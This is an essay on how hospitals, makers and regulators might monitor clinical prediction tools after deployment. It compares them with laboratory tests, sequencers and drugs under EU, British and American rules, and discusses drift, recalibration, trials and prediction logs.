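European device law counts software for the prediction or prognosis of disease as a medical device, and it has no equivalent of the American decision-support exemption. Most prediction tools sold in Europe therefore need a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that governments authorise to assess devices. The EU's AI Act adds further duties for AI in such devices and, unlike the device law, explicitly requires hospitals to monitor it.

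| Rules | The maker's duties | The hospital's duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Collect evidence throughout the device's life, write regular safety reports, report serious incidents within 15 days at most | Few for bought devices, more for devices it builds itself |
| EU AI Act (not yet in force for devices) | Actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life | Follow the instructions, put trained people in charge, check the input data it controls, monitor the tool, keep logs for at least six months, and stop use and tell the maker if it sees a risk |
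| British device rules since June 2025 | Similar to the EU device regulation | None specific to monitoring |
| Digital safety standards in the English NHS | Keep a record of hazards and how it has reduced them | Appoint a clinical safety officer and manage hazards during use and at retirement |

The AI Act comes closest to the way work is divided for scanners. The maker gathers evidence from all users, and each hospital monitors its own copy and can stop using it. The hospital's duty to check input data is especially useful, since only the hospital can see that its laboratory has changed a test kit. But the hospital has to monitor the tool according to the maker's instructions. If these only require users to "remain alert to changes in performance", the hospital can comply while learning very little.

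These duties were due to apply to medical devices in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on that date in May 2026. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed revising the device regulation so that the AI Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices. If that revision passes, the hospital's duties in the table could shrink or disappear. That would be a loss, because the device regulation has few duties to replace them.

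European rules on recalibrating a bought tool are clearer for hospitals than American ones, but hardly more lenient. Anyone who changes a device in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the maker's obligations, and the AI Act has a similar rule for substantial modifications. A separate route covers devices that hospitals make and use themselves. The hospital must have a suitable quality system, show that no product on the market meets its patients' needs equally well, review its experience with the device and correct faults. It may not pass the device on to another organisation. A hospital that fixes a badly calibrated tool can therefore face far more paperwork than one that leaves the tool alone.

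In Great Britain, new rules on postmarket surveillance that took effect in June 2025 require makers to plan how they will collect evidence and to report serious incidents faster. Much medical software there is still in the lowest risk class, so the maker certifies it without an outside assessment. The regulator has long planned to move many of these products into higher classes, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care.

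The English health service already has a role similar to the physicist's. Its safety standard for digital systems requires any organisation that installs such a system to appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in risk management. The officer keeps a log of hazards and approves the system's safety case before launch. The standard barely covers calibration or drift, and one officer may be responsible for everything from prescribing software to the bed-booking system. Still, adding a yearly O:E check to the officer's duties would be easier than creating a new post.

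Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that Britain, the EU and the United States all moved oversight of medical AI from approval towards real-world use in 2026, and that patients will benefit only if somebody enforces and funds the monitoring. Neither enforcement nor funding is certain. Most of the rules above require makers to collect evidence, but none provides the data scientist a small hospital would need to supply it.

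### Accreditation and registries for AI

Radiology departments bought AI early but did not at first apply their scanner practices to it. At an FDA advisory committee meeting in November 2024, one member cited the radiologist Keith Dreyer's reminder that the field had long used AI without an adequate way to monitor it. Another member, Thomas Radman, asked whether a device that worked well at some sites and badly at others should face a full recall. Dreyer suggested that the FDA consider giving responsibilities to the local "deployer".

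A recall is a poor fit for clinical prediction tools because a model can be badly calibrated at one hospital and still work at others, whereas a faulty batch of X-ray tubes causes the same problem for every customer who receives it. Withdrawing the model everywhere would take a working tool away from the other hospitals, but leaving it in use everywhere would expose patients at the first to inaccurate risk estimates. Someone local therefore has to be able to switch it off there.

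In 2024 the ACR started ARCH-AI, a recognition programme for this. To be recognised, a radiology department has to set up a group to govern its AI, keep an inventory of its models, test them before use and monitor them afterwards. It also takes part in Assess-AI, a national registry that collects the models' results along with information from the radiologists' reports. The registry lets a department see how often its radiologists disagree with a model, and whether that rate is unusual compared with other sites.

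The programme recognises good procedures but does not certify that any particular model is accurate. It is also voluntary, whereas a clinic that loses its CT accreditation loses its Medicare payments for CT. Because no payments depend on joining, the departments that join are likely to be those that were already careful.

Prediction tools would gain even more from a registry than radiology AI does. Twenty hospitals with 40 events a year each would have 800 in total, enough to detect an O:E of 1.25 in about two months, whereas one hospital alone would need three years. The pooled data would reveal a fault shared by all the hospitals, such as a model that had become outdated everywhere. A hospital with a purely local fault would still have to detect it from its own 40 events a year.

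A registry for prediction tools would also be harder to build. In radiology, the comparison is ready within hours because a radiologist reads the same scan that the model analysed. A sepsis registry would have to wait for outcomes and allow for the effects of treatment. Its members would have to agree on a definition of sepsis, or their figures would not be comparable.

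## Can they be treated like sequencers and laboratory tests?

The maker of a DNA sequencer sells the machine and the chemicals used up in each run. It promises that the machine reads DNA to a stated accuracy, but it is not responsible for any patient's test result. The laboratory chooses which genes to examine and which software to interpret them with, shows that the whole test works, and signs the report. One sequencer can be used for hundreds of different tests, and its maker may never hear of most of them.

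Epic already sells its second sepsis model a little like a sequencer, since Epic supplies a design and each hospital trains the model on its own patients' data. But an American hospital that trains a model has none of the specific legal duties of a laboratory that develops a test.

| Duty | Who holds it for a sequencing test |
|---|---|
| Detect decline | The laboratory, with its own controls and samples from outside |
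| Repair | The maker for the machine and chemicals, the laboratory for the test and its software |
| Authorise | The laboratory's director for each test and each change, the FDA for machines and kits sold for diagnosis |
| End use | The laboratory's director, or the federal government if the laboratory keeps failing |
| Pay | The laboratory, out of the fees it charges for tests |

### From validation to inspection

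Almost every American laboratory that tests human specimens for medical care needs a certificate under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the public insurance programmes, enforces it. Simple tests such as urine dipsticks are exempt from most of the rules, but sequencing is not.

*Analytic Systems*, part of the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires laboratories to check a test before using it on patients. A laboratory that uses an FDA-cleared test unchanged must show that it can match the maker's accuracy, precision and range of reportable results, and check that the maker's normal values suit its own patients. A laboratory that alters the test or builds its own must establish all these figures itself, along with the smallest amount the test can detect and the substances that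 interfere with it.

A hospital that corrects the predictions of a vendor's prediction tool risks being treated as a manufacturer under the medical device rules. Under rules like those for laboratory tests, it could make the correction as long as it first proved that the altered tool worked.

After that, on each day that it tests patients, the laboratory also tests controls, which are samples whose contents it knows. A test that gives a number needs controls at two different concentrations, and a yes-or-no test needs a positive and a negative control. If a control fails, staff cannot report patients' results from that run, and they must review every patient's result since the last successful control.

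This duty to look back is a practical reason to check often. If a hospital with 10,000 patients a year tested its tool's data connections daily, a failed test would mean reviewing about 27 patients, compared with more than 800 if it tested monthly.

The laboratory must verify its calibration at a low, a middle and a high value at least every six months, and again after changing all the chemicals or replacing a critical part. The eCFR defines this calibration as adjusting an instrument so that its signal matches a known concentration, which does not involve event rates. Checking at three levels would still be useful for prediction tools, because their errors at high and low risks can cancel out in a single O:E.

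Laboratories also undergo proficiency testing, in which an approved outside programme sends them samples without the answers and grades their results. Programmes usually send five samples at a time, three times a year, according to CMS's *Proficiency Testing and PT Referral* (2024). eCFR's *Proficiency Testing Programs by Specialty and Subspecialty* sets a minimum of two rounds a year for tuberculosis and related bacteria. The laboratory's usual staff must test the samples in the usual way, without extra repeats.

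A laboratory that cheats by sending its samples to another laboratory can lose its certificate, and its director can lose the right to run any laboratory for two years. A laboratory that fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, may have to stop offering the test until it passes two in a row.

Laboratories must take part in proficiency testing only for a list of common tests, which does not include gene sequencing. For any other test, the laboratory must verify the test's accuracy at least twice a year, for instance by splitting a patient's specimen with another laboratory. New York State's Wadsworth Center also applies this check to calculated results.

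A new test kit for the enzyme LDH shifted the inputs of Clalit's model. LDH is on the compulsory list, but that would not necessarily protect a model, because two kits can give different results that are both within the permitted margin of error. The laboratory would pass with either kit, so somebody would still have to tell the people who run the model about the change.

One named person, the laboratory director, is responsible for all this. eCFR's *§ 493.1445 Standard; Laboratory director responsibilities* lets directors delegate tasks but not responsibility. They must visit the laboratory at least once every six months and may direct no more than five laboratories. They must approve, sign and date every change in procedure before staff use it, and the laboratory keeps the old version with its dates of use.

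Inspectors normally visit laboratories every two years, though eCFR's *Subpart Q—Inspection* allows CMS to choose another interval or reinspect at any time. Many laboratories use a private accreditor instead, but CMS can inspect these laboratories too. A laboratory that refuses an inspection loses its Medicare and Medicaid payments and may lose its certificate.

These rules require a laboratory to measure correctly, but not to show that the measurement predicts disease or helps patients. That gap matters little for potassium, because doctors already know what a high level means. It matters much more for a prediction tool, whose score is useful only if it predicts the outcome. A hospital could follow the laboratory rules fully and show only that its software calculates the score correctly, so it would also need to check PPV and O:E regularly.

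### When the sequence stays the same but its meaning changes

Suppose a woman with a family history of breast cancer has a genetic test, and the laboratory finds a change in her *BRCA1* gene that nobody has studied. Laboratories sort such variants into five classes, from benign to pathogenic, and put this one in the middle class, uncertain significance. Six years later, researchers have found it in enough other families to call it likely pathogenic. Her DNA and the stored sequence haven't changed, but her doctor might now discuss surgery with her.

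Reclassification is common. Myriad Genetics, an American testing company, tested 1.45 million people for hereditary cancer risk between 2006 and 2016, and about a quarter of its uncertain results later moved to another class. Most of the variants involved turned out to be harmless or probably harmless. Databases can also classify the same variant differently at the same time. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (İlgen, Tolias and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to differences in curation, conflicting findings and a lack of laboratory experiments on what the variants do. It argues that better software won't settle these conflicts because it may simply retrieve them.

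When a prediction tool is recalibrated or a genetic variant is reclassified, the same patient data can lead to different advice. In neither case does anyone have a clear duty to recontact earlier patients. For a genetic test, the laboratory has the sequence and may see the new evidence, but it usually has no direct contact with the patient. The doctor who ordered the test may have retired, and the patient has no reason to ask whether the interpretation has changed. In 2019 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics said that the laboratory, the doctor and the patient share responsibility for recontact, which in practice makes it easy for each to leave it to the others.

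The federal rules are much firmer about cervical smears. When a laboratory finds a serious abnormality, it must re-examine the woman's normal smears from the previous five years, if it still has them. If it finds a discrepancy that affects her current care, it must notify her doctor and issue an amended report.

Hospitals could adopt a similar rule for prediction tools, but only where an old prediction still guides care. A ten-year heart risk needs correcting because the patient's treatment may still depend on it, as it did after the QRISK2 error, but last month's sepsis score doesn't. Correcting predictions would often take less work than it does for genetic variants, because experts have to review a variant's evidence, whereas a computer can run a new model on stored data overnight and list the patients who cross the threshold.

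The parallel is weaker because the changes have different causes. A variant's biological effect stays much the same while the evidence about it grows, so laboratories should gradually agree, and one laboratory's discovery helps all the others. But the risk associated with a given set of measurements changes as treatment changes, so a hospital's recalibration won't stay accurate indefinitely, and it may be wrong for another hospital nearby.

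### How laboratories change their software

A sequencer produces millions of short fragments of DNA. Software then matches the fragments to a reference genome, lists the places where the patient differs, and looks up those differences in a catalogue. Laboratories call this chain of programs a pipeline. The programs and the catalogue each have their own version. Under professional guidelines from 2018, laboratories should validate the pipeline as a whole, record the versions they use, and validate again after any significant change.

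COLA (2025), an American accreditor, asks laboratories to validate every change to a test they have developed, but to re-establish only the performance figures that the change may affect. A laboratory needs to check its interpretations when it adopts a new catalogue, and to test a new matching program on stored sequences with known variants. A hospital could do the same with a prediction tool, testing the inputs after repairing a data field, calibration and the number of alerts after changing the intercept, and everything after retraining.

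*Mycobacterium tuberculosis resistance prediction and lineage classification from genome sequencing* (Schleusener, Köser and colleagues, 2017) shows how much the catalogue matters. It compares five free tools that predict which drugs a patient's tuberculosis will resist. The researchers ran the same sequences from 91 Sierra Leonean strains through each tool and compared the predictions with the results of growing the bacteria in the presence of each drug.

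| Tool | Isoniazid resistance detected (29 strains) | Streptomycin resistance detected (37 strains) | Resistance mutations missed because they were not in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASTB | 83% | 30% | Unknown |
| KvarQ | 79% | 57% | 35 |
| Mykrobe Predictor TB | 79% | 57% | 40 |
| PhyResSE | 93% | 84% | 10 |
| TBProfiler | 90% | 57% | 24 |

Most of the disagreement came from the catalogues rather than from reading the DNA. PhyResSE did best, but one of the researchers had led its development, and the group had studied these strains before.

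TBProfiler also wrongly reported seven strains as resistant to isoniazid, one of the main tuberculosis drugs, because of a harmless mutation that its developers had said they excluded. The error appeared only in the version that users install on their own computers, not on the website. Two laboratories using TBProfiler could therefore have chosen different drugs for the same patient.

CASTB published no catalogue and did not list the mutations behind its answers. Schleusener and colleagues had to test it on three strains carrying a particular mutation to find out whether it recognised that mutation. They concluded that nobody should use such a black box clinically. The same objection applies to vendors that hide how their risk models work.

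They worried more about maintenance. None of the five tools had all the features that regulators require, such as version control and record-keeping, and the researchers doubted that academics would keep the tools up to date. They wanted a way to make the tools last without handing them to a private monopoly. They were a little too pessimistic, since TBProfiler's developers kept updating it for years and the World Health Organization has published a shared catalogue since 2021. But tuberculosis is a global emergency with its own funders. A readmission model that a university wrote for one hospital has no such backing, and its upkeep may depend on whether one researcher stays in the job.

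### Models built in hospitals and tests built in laboratories

The Congressional Research Service defines a laboratory-developed test as one that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. Examples include most newborn screening and some genomic tests for cancer. Duke's Sepsis Watch, which the hospital built for its own patients, is a close equivalent.

For decades the FDA said it could regulate these tests as devices, but it mostly chose not to. In May 2024 it issued a rule to end that policy in stages. The rule added "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to the definition of diagnostic products. Laboratories would eventually have had to meet device requirements, including FDA review of many riskier tests before sale.

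Two laboratory associations sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck the rule down. Arnold & Porter's *LDTs Are Not Devices Under the FDCA* (2025) quotes the holding that "laboratory-developed test services are not medical 'devices'". The court reasoned that a device is a physical product, while a laboratory test is a service that professionals perform. The government did not appeal, and the agency removed the ten words that September.

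FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025) estimates that vacating the rule saves laboratories and others about $1.4 billion a year, while the public forgoes benefits worth about $3.7 billion. The ranges are wide ($0.7 to $3.9 billion for the savings and $1.0 to $11.8 billion for the forgone benefits), so the FDA accepts that the savings may exceed the forgone benefits. The estimates exclude any effect on the development of new tests.

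Some lawyers think the court's reasoning could also apply to software. National Law Review's *District Court Strikes Down FDA's LDT Rule* (2025) asks whether the FDA may, or even must, now reconsider products that consist only of software. ADLM, a professional society for laboratory medicine, points to a footnote in the decision about the FDA's claim that software can be a device although it is "an intangible thing". Covington's *FDA's LDT Rule Struck Down by Federal District Court* (2025) says the FDA may instead turn its attention to the software and other supplies that laboratories buy.

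A vendor would be unwise to rely on the decision. In the Cures Act, Congress set out conditions under which software is not a device, which would be pointless if no software were a device. The FDA still treats some decision-support software as devices in its January 2026 guidance, issued after the ruling. A district court's decision also doesn't bind other courts. And a company that sells the same model to hundreds of hospitals looks much more like a manufacturer than like a professional performing a service.

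A hospital with its own model has a better argument for being treated like a laboratory, because its staff build the tool and use it on their own patients. But the laboratory rules still wouldn't cover the model, because CLIA applies to tests on material from the human body, and a hospital model such as Sepsis Watch uses data from a patient's record. The hospital would therefore have the freedom of a laboratory without the required controls, director or inspections.

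### Should hospitals have accredited prediction laboratories?

A hospital could accept those duties along with the freedom by running its prediction tools as it runs its blood tests, from a department with a responsible director, written procedures and an outside accreditor. The table shows how the main requirements would apply to prediction tools.

| Laboratory requirement | Equivalent for a prediction tool | How well it carries over |
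|---|---|---|
| Validation before use | Test on the hospital's own past patients, then silently on current ones | Well, if there are enough events |
| Daily controls | A fictional patient with a known score | Well, but only for the software and data connections |
| Six-monthly calibration check | Compare predicted and actual rates at low, medium and high risks | Partly, because outcomes arrive late and treatment affects them |
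| Proficiency testing | Old patient records from an outside body | Partly, because it cannot test predictions about current patients |
| Responsible director | A named person who can switch the tool off | Well |
| Inspection | Outside review of the records, including past failures | Fairly well, though it tests procedures more than accuracy |

The main attraction of treating prediction tools like laboratory tests is that much of the drift in their performance has local causes. A director who had to sign off on every change before use would have a reason to test the tool before a new laboratory kit or a wider rollout affected patients.

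Small hospitals would struggle to find directors and staff. If each director could take on five hospitals, as in the laboratory rules, the roughly 6,000 American hospitals would still need about 1,200 directors, plus staff for the daily work. Small hospitals already send unusual blood tests to large reference laboratories, and they could have a larger hospital run and check their tools in the same way, though a hospital that runs its model for others starts to look like a vendor. The larger hospital would also need the smaller one's outcomes to know whether the predictions were right, whereas a potassium level means the same wherever a laboratory measures it. Five small hospitals that shared a director would still each have too few events to check calibration quickly.

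Proficiency testing is the hardest part to copy. Programme organisers can post a bacterial sample to laboratories because they know, or can establish, what is in it. They cannot do the same with next month's sepsis cases, because the outcomes are not yet known. They could send old records with the outcomes removed, but a predicted risk of 20% is neither right nor wrong for one patient, and five patients are far too few to assess calibration.

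Grading by consensus would also cause problems. For bacteria, programmes normally accept as correct the answer that at least 80% of expert laboratories, or of all participants, agree on. Prediction tools at different hospitals ought to disagree when the hospitals' event rates differ, so this method would penalise a hospital for calibrating its tool properly. Consensus can be wrong even for laboratory tests. In the tuberculosis comparison, each of the other four tools missed at least ten streptomycin-resistant strains that PhyResSE detected. If they all missed the same strains, enough tools agreed on the wrong answer to meet the 80% threshold.

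Blind samples would work better for checking how hospitals decide which patients had the event. An outside body could send each hospital five anonymous charts three times a year and ask which patients had sepsis and when it began. The events have already happened, so experts can agree on an answer, which should be the same at every hospital. At 20 minutes a chart, this would take a clinician five hours a year. The checks would also make the hospitals' figures comparable, which a shared registry needs.

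Quality would still vary between prediction laboratories, partly because a hospital that builds a tool has an interest in finding that it works. In *Defining Replicability of Prediction Rules*, Parmigiani (2023) distinguishes between a model's developers, users and assessors, and notes that their interests rarely coincide fully. A hospital with an in-house model fills all three roles. By contrast, the VA was testing other developers' products that it might use when it compared seven algorithms for reading retinal images at two of its sites.

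In 2024, researchers and federal officials proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories" to assess health AI independently. These laboratories could catch a weak model before a hospital adopts it, and could give in-house teams the outside assessor they lack. They could not detect that blood results arrive late or that a ward routine has changed at a particular hospital, so they would supplement a local director rather than replace one. A hospital that cannot share or hire a director would be safer if it avoided building or retraining models and used only tools that someone else has agreed to check on its patients.

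## Can they be treated like drugs?

A drug company has to show in trials that its product helps patients before it can sell it. Makers of software, scanners and sequencers rarely have to do this, and a laboratory has to show that its test measures correctly but not that it helps patients. Regulators also monitor a drug for as long as it is on sale, and they can restrict or withdraw it.

### From first trial to withdrawal

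A company usually tests a new drug in people in three stages. It gives the drug to a few dozen volunteers to find a tolerable dose, then to perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In the last stage, researchers randomly assign hundreds or thousands of patients to either the new drug or a comparison, which may be a placebo or an existing treatment, and compare the groups' outcomes. Since 1962, American law has required evidence that a drug works, in addition to evidence that it is safe.

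When the FDA approves a drug, it also approves a label that lists the drug's indications (the diseases and patients it is for), the dose, the known harms, and the people who should not take it. The company may promote the drug only for those indications. Doctors may prescribe it off-label, meaning for other purposes, but they decide this patient by patient.

Once the drug is on sale, the company has 15 days to tell the FDA about any serious and unexpected reaction it learns of. Doctors and patients can send reports too, but US law generally does not require them to. Reports alone cannot show how many people took the drug without trouble, so the FDA also searches insurance claims and health records through a network called Sentinel. The insurers and health systems keep their own data, run the FDA's query and send back totals. If the drug turns out to be dangerous, the FDA can add a warning,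 limit who may prescribe it or withdraw its approval, though the company often withdraws the drug first.

| Duty | Who holds it for a drug |
|---|---|
| Detect decline | The company, which must collect reports of harm, and the FDA, which also searches health records |
| Repair | The company for the product and its label, the doctor for each patient's dose |
| Authorise | The FDA, for the drug and for most important changes to it |
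| End use | The doctor for one patient, the company or the FDA for everybody |
| Pay | The company, out of the drug's price |

The hospital has only a small role in this table. It stores the drug and gives it correctly, but nobody expects its pharmacists to prove every year that the drug still works. The same arrangement for prediction tools would be attractive to a small hospital with no data scientist.

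A label would also help with prediction tools. When Vanderbilt extended its suicide-risk model to a much broader group of patients, this resembled off-label prescribing, except that a hospital can extend a model to thousands of patients by changing one setting. A label naming the intended patients would at least have shown that the change needed new evidence.

### Three devices out of 1,357

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) examined how much evidence of this kind exists for AI devices. They used the FDA's database and the American College of Radiology's catalogue to identify every AI-enabled device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They then searched for studies of each device in ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial register, and PubMed, an index of medical papers.

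| Evidence found | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| An evaluation of patient-centred outcomes, such as deaths, complications or readmissions | 3 | 0.2% |

Many of the studies were weaker than a drug trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues class 62% of them as observational, meaning researchers did not decide which patients got the device. They also find that many studies left out vulnerable patients. The physician Ashoo (2026) adds in *1,357 Devices Cleared, 3 Tested* that 82% used diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome. These percentages match 21 and 28 of the 34 studies.

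The counts are probably somewhat too low. A search like this can miss a trial registered under a hospital's name, under a product's former name or only in a European register. The FDA's list has a separate entry for each authorisation, so a product with several authorised versions counts several times. Some of the devices were also too new to have a finished trial. But even if the search missed nine out of ten evaluations of patient outcomes, the true figure would be about 30 devices, or 2%.

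Some of the 1,357 devices may not have needed such a trial. Most AI devices are for radiology, and for software that measures the volume of an organ, showing that the measurement is accurate may be enough evidence. The argument for a trial is stronger for a sepsis alert, whose only purpose is to make staff act sooner. But the review omits many tools like this because vendors such as Epic released theirs without FDA clearance.

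### Are trials too slow?

The usual objection, that a trial takes years and may end up testing a version nobody uses any more, is serious for a tool that its maker recalibrates twice a year but weaker for the tools that hospitals have actually bought. A trial large enough to detect a fall in sepsis deaths from 15% to 13.5% needs about 17,000 patients. Forty hospitals with 400 cases a year each could enrol them in 13 months, though randomising by ward would take longer. Epic's first sepsis model was on sale for four years before its replacement came out, and 125 organisations were still running it in 2025. Results from a trial started in 2018 would have been useful for years.

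Drug regulators also don't demand a new trial for every new version of a drug. A company that wants to sell a generic copy has to show that it delivers about as much of the drug to the blood as the original does. Roughly speaking, the amount must be between 80% and 125% of the original's, allowing for chance. The original trials then count for the copy too.

A similar rule could work for updates to prediction tools. Suppose a trial has shown that a tool helps when it flags 1,000 out of 10,000 patients. The maker then updates the model, and the new version also flags 1,000 of those 10,000 patients, including 950 of the same people. Care could change for only 100 patients, the 50 who lose their alert and the 50 who gain one. The trial's result very probably still holds, and the maker would only have to show that the swap did no harm. Epic's second sepsis model would not have qualified, because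 it uses different inputs and a different definition of sepsis. It was closer to a new drug, and a new trial would have been reasonable.

The cost of trials is a harder problem than the time they take. A drug company recovers that cost while nobody else may sell a copy of the drug. Abulibdeh and colleagues blame the shortage of trials partly on financial incentives and on the FDA's practice of authorising devices because they resemble earlier ones. A maker that pays for a trial may help its competitors, who can get clearance by showing that their devices resemble its product.

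Many of these companies are also small. *A Typology of Existing Machine Learning–Based Predictive Analytic Tools* (Nichol, 2021) identified 106 American prediction products from 96 companies, using news and research from 2015 to 2019. Of these companies, 34 had 50 or fewer employees, and 82 were software companies, whose staff may never have run a clinical trial. If every readmission score needed a trial of 17,000 patients, most of these products would disappear, including some good ones. It would be more sensible to require one good trial for each kind of tool that prompts urgent treatment, and to accept accuracy tests for later versions and for tools that do little harm when they are wrong.

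### The same tablet in a different hospital

The main objection to treating prediction tools like drugs is that the tools have no fixed composition. A drug trial in Michigan is good evidence of how the drug will work in Georgia, because the tablets are identical and human bodies are fairly similar. Nichol calls prediction tools constantly and inherently mutable, which makes it hard to say what the finished product is.

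That description is too strong for most tools. The weights in the VA's score and the first Epic model did not change in five years. But how well a model works varies from place to place, which is why Michigan and Emory needed such different thresholds for the second Epic model. The effect on patients also depends on what the laboratory sends, who receives the alert and what that person has time to do. A trial therefore tests a model together with one hospital's way of using it. If a nurse at the trial hospital calls the doctor about every high score, the result may not hold at a hospital where the score appears in a column that nobody reads.

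The effect of a drug can depend on local conditions too. An antibiotic's composition never changes, but it stops working as bacteria become resistant, which happens faster in some towns than in others. Using the antibiotic contributes to that resistance, much as using a prediction tool changes the outcomes later used to judge it. A national regulator could not tell each hospital which antibiotics still work there, so hospital laboratories publish a table, usually once a year, of how often each antibiotic works against each local bacterial species. American guidelines advise leaving out any species with fewer than 30 samples, so small hospitals combine several years of samples or pool theirs with nearby hospitals.

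With antibiotics, the company and the regulator establish that the drug can work, and each hospital keeps checking whether it still works there. Prediction tools need this division of responsibility more than any other part of drug practice. The check is easier for antibiotics, because a laboratory can test bacteria in a dish within days, without waiting to see what happens to the patients.

### Why nobody reports gradual drift

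The drug system's oldest way of finding harm is to ask people to report it. ECRI (2026), an American patient-safety nonprofit, extended its Problem Reporting Network in August to capture and investigate AI-related errors, and called for more data on them. By November it had begun receiving reports, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026).

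Such a network is good at collecting failures that somebody can see, such as a score attached to the wrong patient or an alert that never arrived. All the other hospitals can then learn from one hospital's report. The network is badly suited to detecting gradual drift. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, the tool misses 200 of the 400 events in an ordinary year. Suppose its sensitivity falls from 50% to 45%, so that it misses 220. The 20 extra patients look no different from the 200 it would have missed anyway. Even an attentive doctor who reviewed every case would have nothing to report, because the fault appears only in the total. Kolla and colleagues likewise could find the fall in the VA score's PPV only by counting.

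Drug regulators know this problem well. Side-effect reports are best at revealing rare and striking harms, such as liver failure in a healthy young person, and bad at revealing that a drug makes a common event more common. In 2004 Merck withdrew Vioxx, a painkiller that millions of people had taken over five years, after a randomised trial of about 2,600 people found heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events in 46 of those who took the drug and 26 of those who took a placebo. A doctor whose 65-year-old patient had a heart attack had little reason to suspect the painkiller.

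Staff at the intensive care unit in Bern noticed one fault in the BEACON model but missed a more dangerous one. Noori and colleagues report that clinicians complained of frequent alarms just after patients arrived, and the model's log confirmed that 16.5% of all alarms fell in the first hour. These early alarms were about as common among patients who stayed stable as among those who later deteriorated, so the unit stopped sending them to doctors. No one at the bedside had noticed that the predicted risk fell as the latest laboratory result got older, because a missing alarm is hard for staff to notice.

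### Algorithmovigilance and a log of every prediction

Pharmacovigilance is the study of drugs' harms after approval. In 2021 Peter Embí, later a co-author of Vanderbilt's framework for maintaining prediction tools, proposed "algorithmovigilance" as its counterpart for algorithms in health care. The term covers methods for monitoring, understanding and preventing the algorithms' adverse effects, including those that fall mainly on some groups of patients. It implies that health systems should look for harm continuously, as the FDA does for drugs with Sentinel, rather than wait for complaints.

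Sentinel relies on pharmacy records of which patient received which product on which day. Researchers can use these records to compare patients who took a drug with similar people who took something else. For prediction tools, there is usually no equivalent record of which version of a model produced a score, who saw the score and what they did next. The audit log of an ordinary records system shows who opened a patient's chart, but not what a model predicted.

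Noori and colleagues want to fill this gap with MedLog, a common format for recording each use of medical AI. They call it a global log, though it is not one worldwide database. Each time a model runs, the software records nine fields: a header with the time and place, the model and its version, the user, the patient, the inputs, the model's intermediate steps, the output, the outcome and any user feedback. The software writes the first part before the model has finished, so a record exists even if the model crashes, and it can add the outcome weeks later. The team tried MedLog in four places.

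| Place | Purpose of the tool | Days | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warn of failing circulation or breathing | 114 | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Follow the severity of tetanus using wearable sensors | 289 | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Report on the quality of sepsis care | 89 | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Predict missed appointments | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

The pilots are good evidence that hospitals can keep such a log and that it reveals faults quickly. They provide little evidence about slow drift, because none lasted a year and three had very few patients. The log also doesn't establish who had sepsis. Hospitals are to fill in its outcome field when feasible, and outcomes are the data they find hardest to collect.

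The amount of data could become a problem. A score that refreshes every 15 minutes for 500 inpatients produces 48,000 predictions a day, or 17.5 million a year. MedLog allows hospitals to keep detailed records only for a sample, which they can choose by risk. Sampling by risk would suit an investigation of alarms, but the sample also has to include enough low-risk patients for the hospital to tell whether the tool has begun to miss cases.

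Vendors would also have to cooperate, since only they can make a proprietary tool record its version and inputs in the log. An Epic employee co-authored MedLog, which is mildly encouraging, but nothing yet obliges the company to adopt it.

The FDA has taken a smaller step towards active surveillance. On 3 December 2026 ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform in real use. According to a Taiwanese news report, *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026), ECRI will recruit hospitals to an advisory group and ask them for 12 months of operating data, test selected devices in its own laboratory, and post the results on a public dashboard. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, gave no timetable, budget or hospital names when he described the work in November.

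The contract at least pays somebody to measure performance across hospitals, which a reporting network cannot do. But twelve months is a short time: a year of data on the VA's score, from December 2016 to December 2017, would have shown its PPV rising slightly. The hospitals that volunteer are also likely to be the well-organised ones. The contract concerns FDA-regulated devices, so it may leave out the many prediction tools that vendors sell without clearance.

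### Should approval expire?

Another proposal is regular recertification, in which a tool's approval would lapse after a fixed period unless somebody showed that it still worked on recent patients. There is some precedent in medicines, since European law has long limited a new drug's first authorisation to five years, but American drug approvals have no expiry date.

At present, a neglected tool stays in use until someone proves that it is failing, which a hospital with 40 events a year may never manage. If tools had to be recertified, a neglected one would lose its approval and go out of use. That would protect patients from forgotten models, but it could also take away a useful tool because a small company missed a deadline.

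No single recertification interval suits every tool, since some decline within months and others hold up for years. A new test kit or a wider rollout could also come a week after certification, so changes like these should trigger a fresh check whatever the date. Recertifying a model on pooled data would not reveal that a data field had stopped reaching the model at one hospital. The maker could reasonably renew the evidence for the model, while each hospital confirms that its own inputs and number of alerts are still normal.

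Coleman sensibly proposes testing a device often at first, then lengthening the interval each time it passes. This would catch unstable devices early and keep down the cost of checking stable ones.

### Is it enough to watch the unpredictable tools?

Coleman argues more broadly that surveillance should cover only some devices. The FDA has admitted that it lacks the staff to expand its monitoring much, and it has limited legal power to order studies of devices already on sale. Every extra requirement also favours rich hospitals over poor ones. He would therefore concentrate surveillance on devices that are both unpredictable and capable of serious harm, and leave the rest to the ordinary safety system. Health systems using the same device would share summary figures through a registry, without exposing patients' records or the maker's code.

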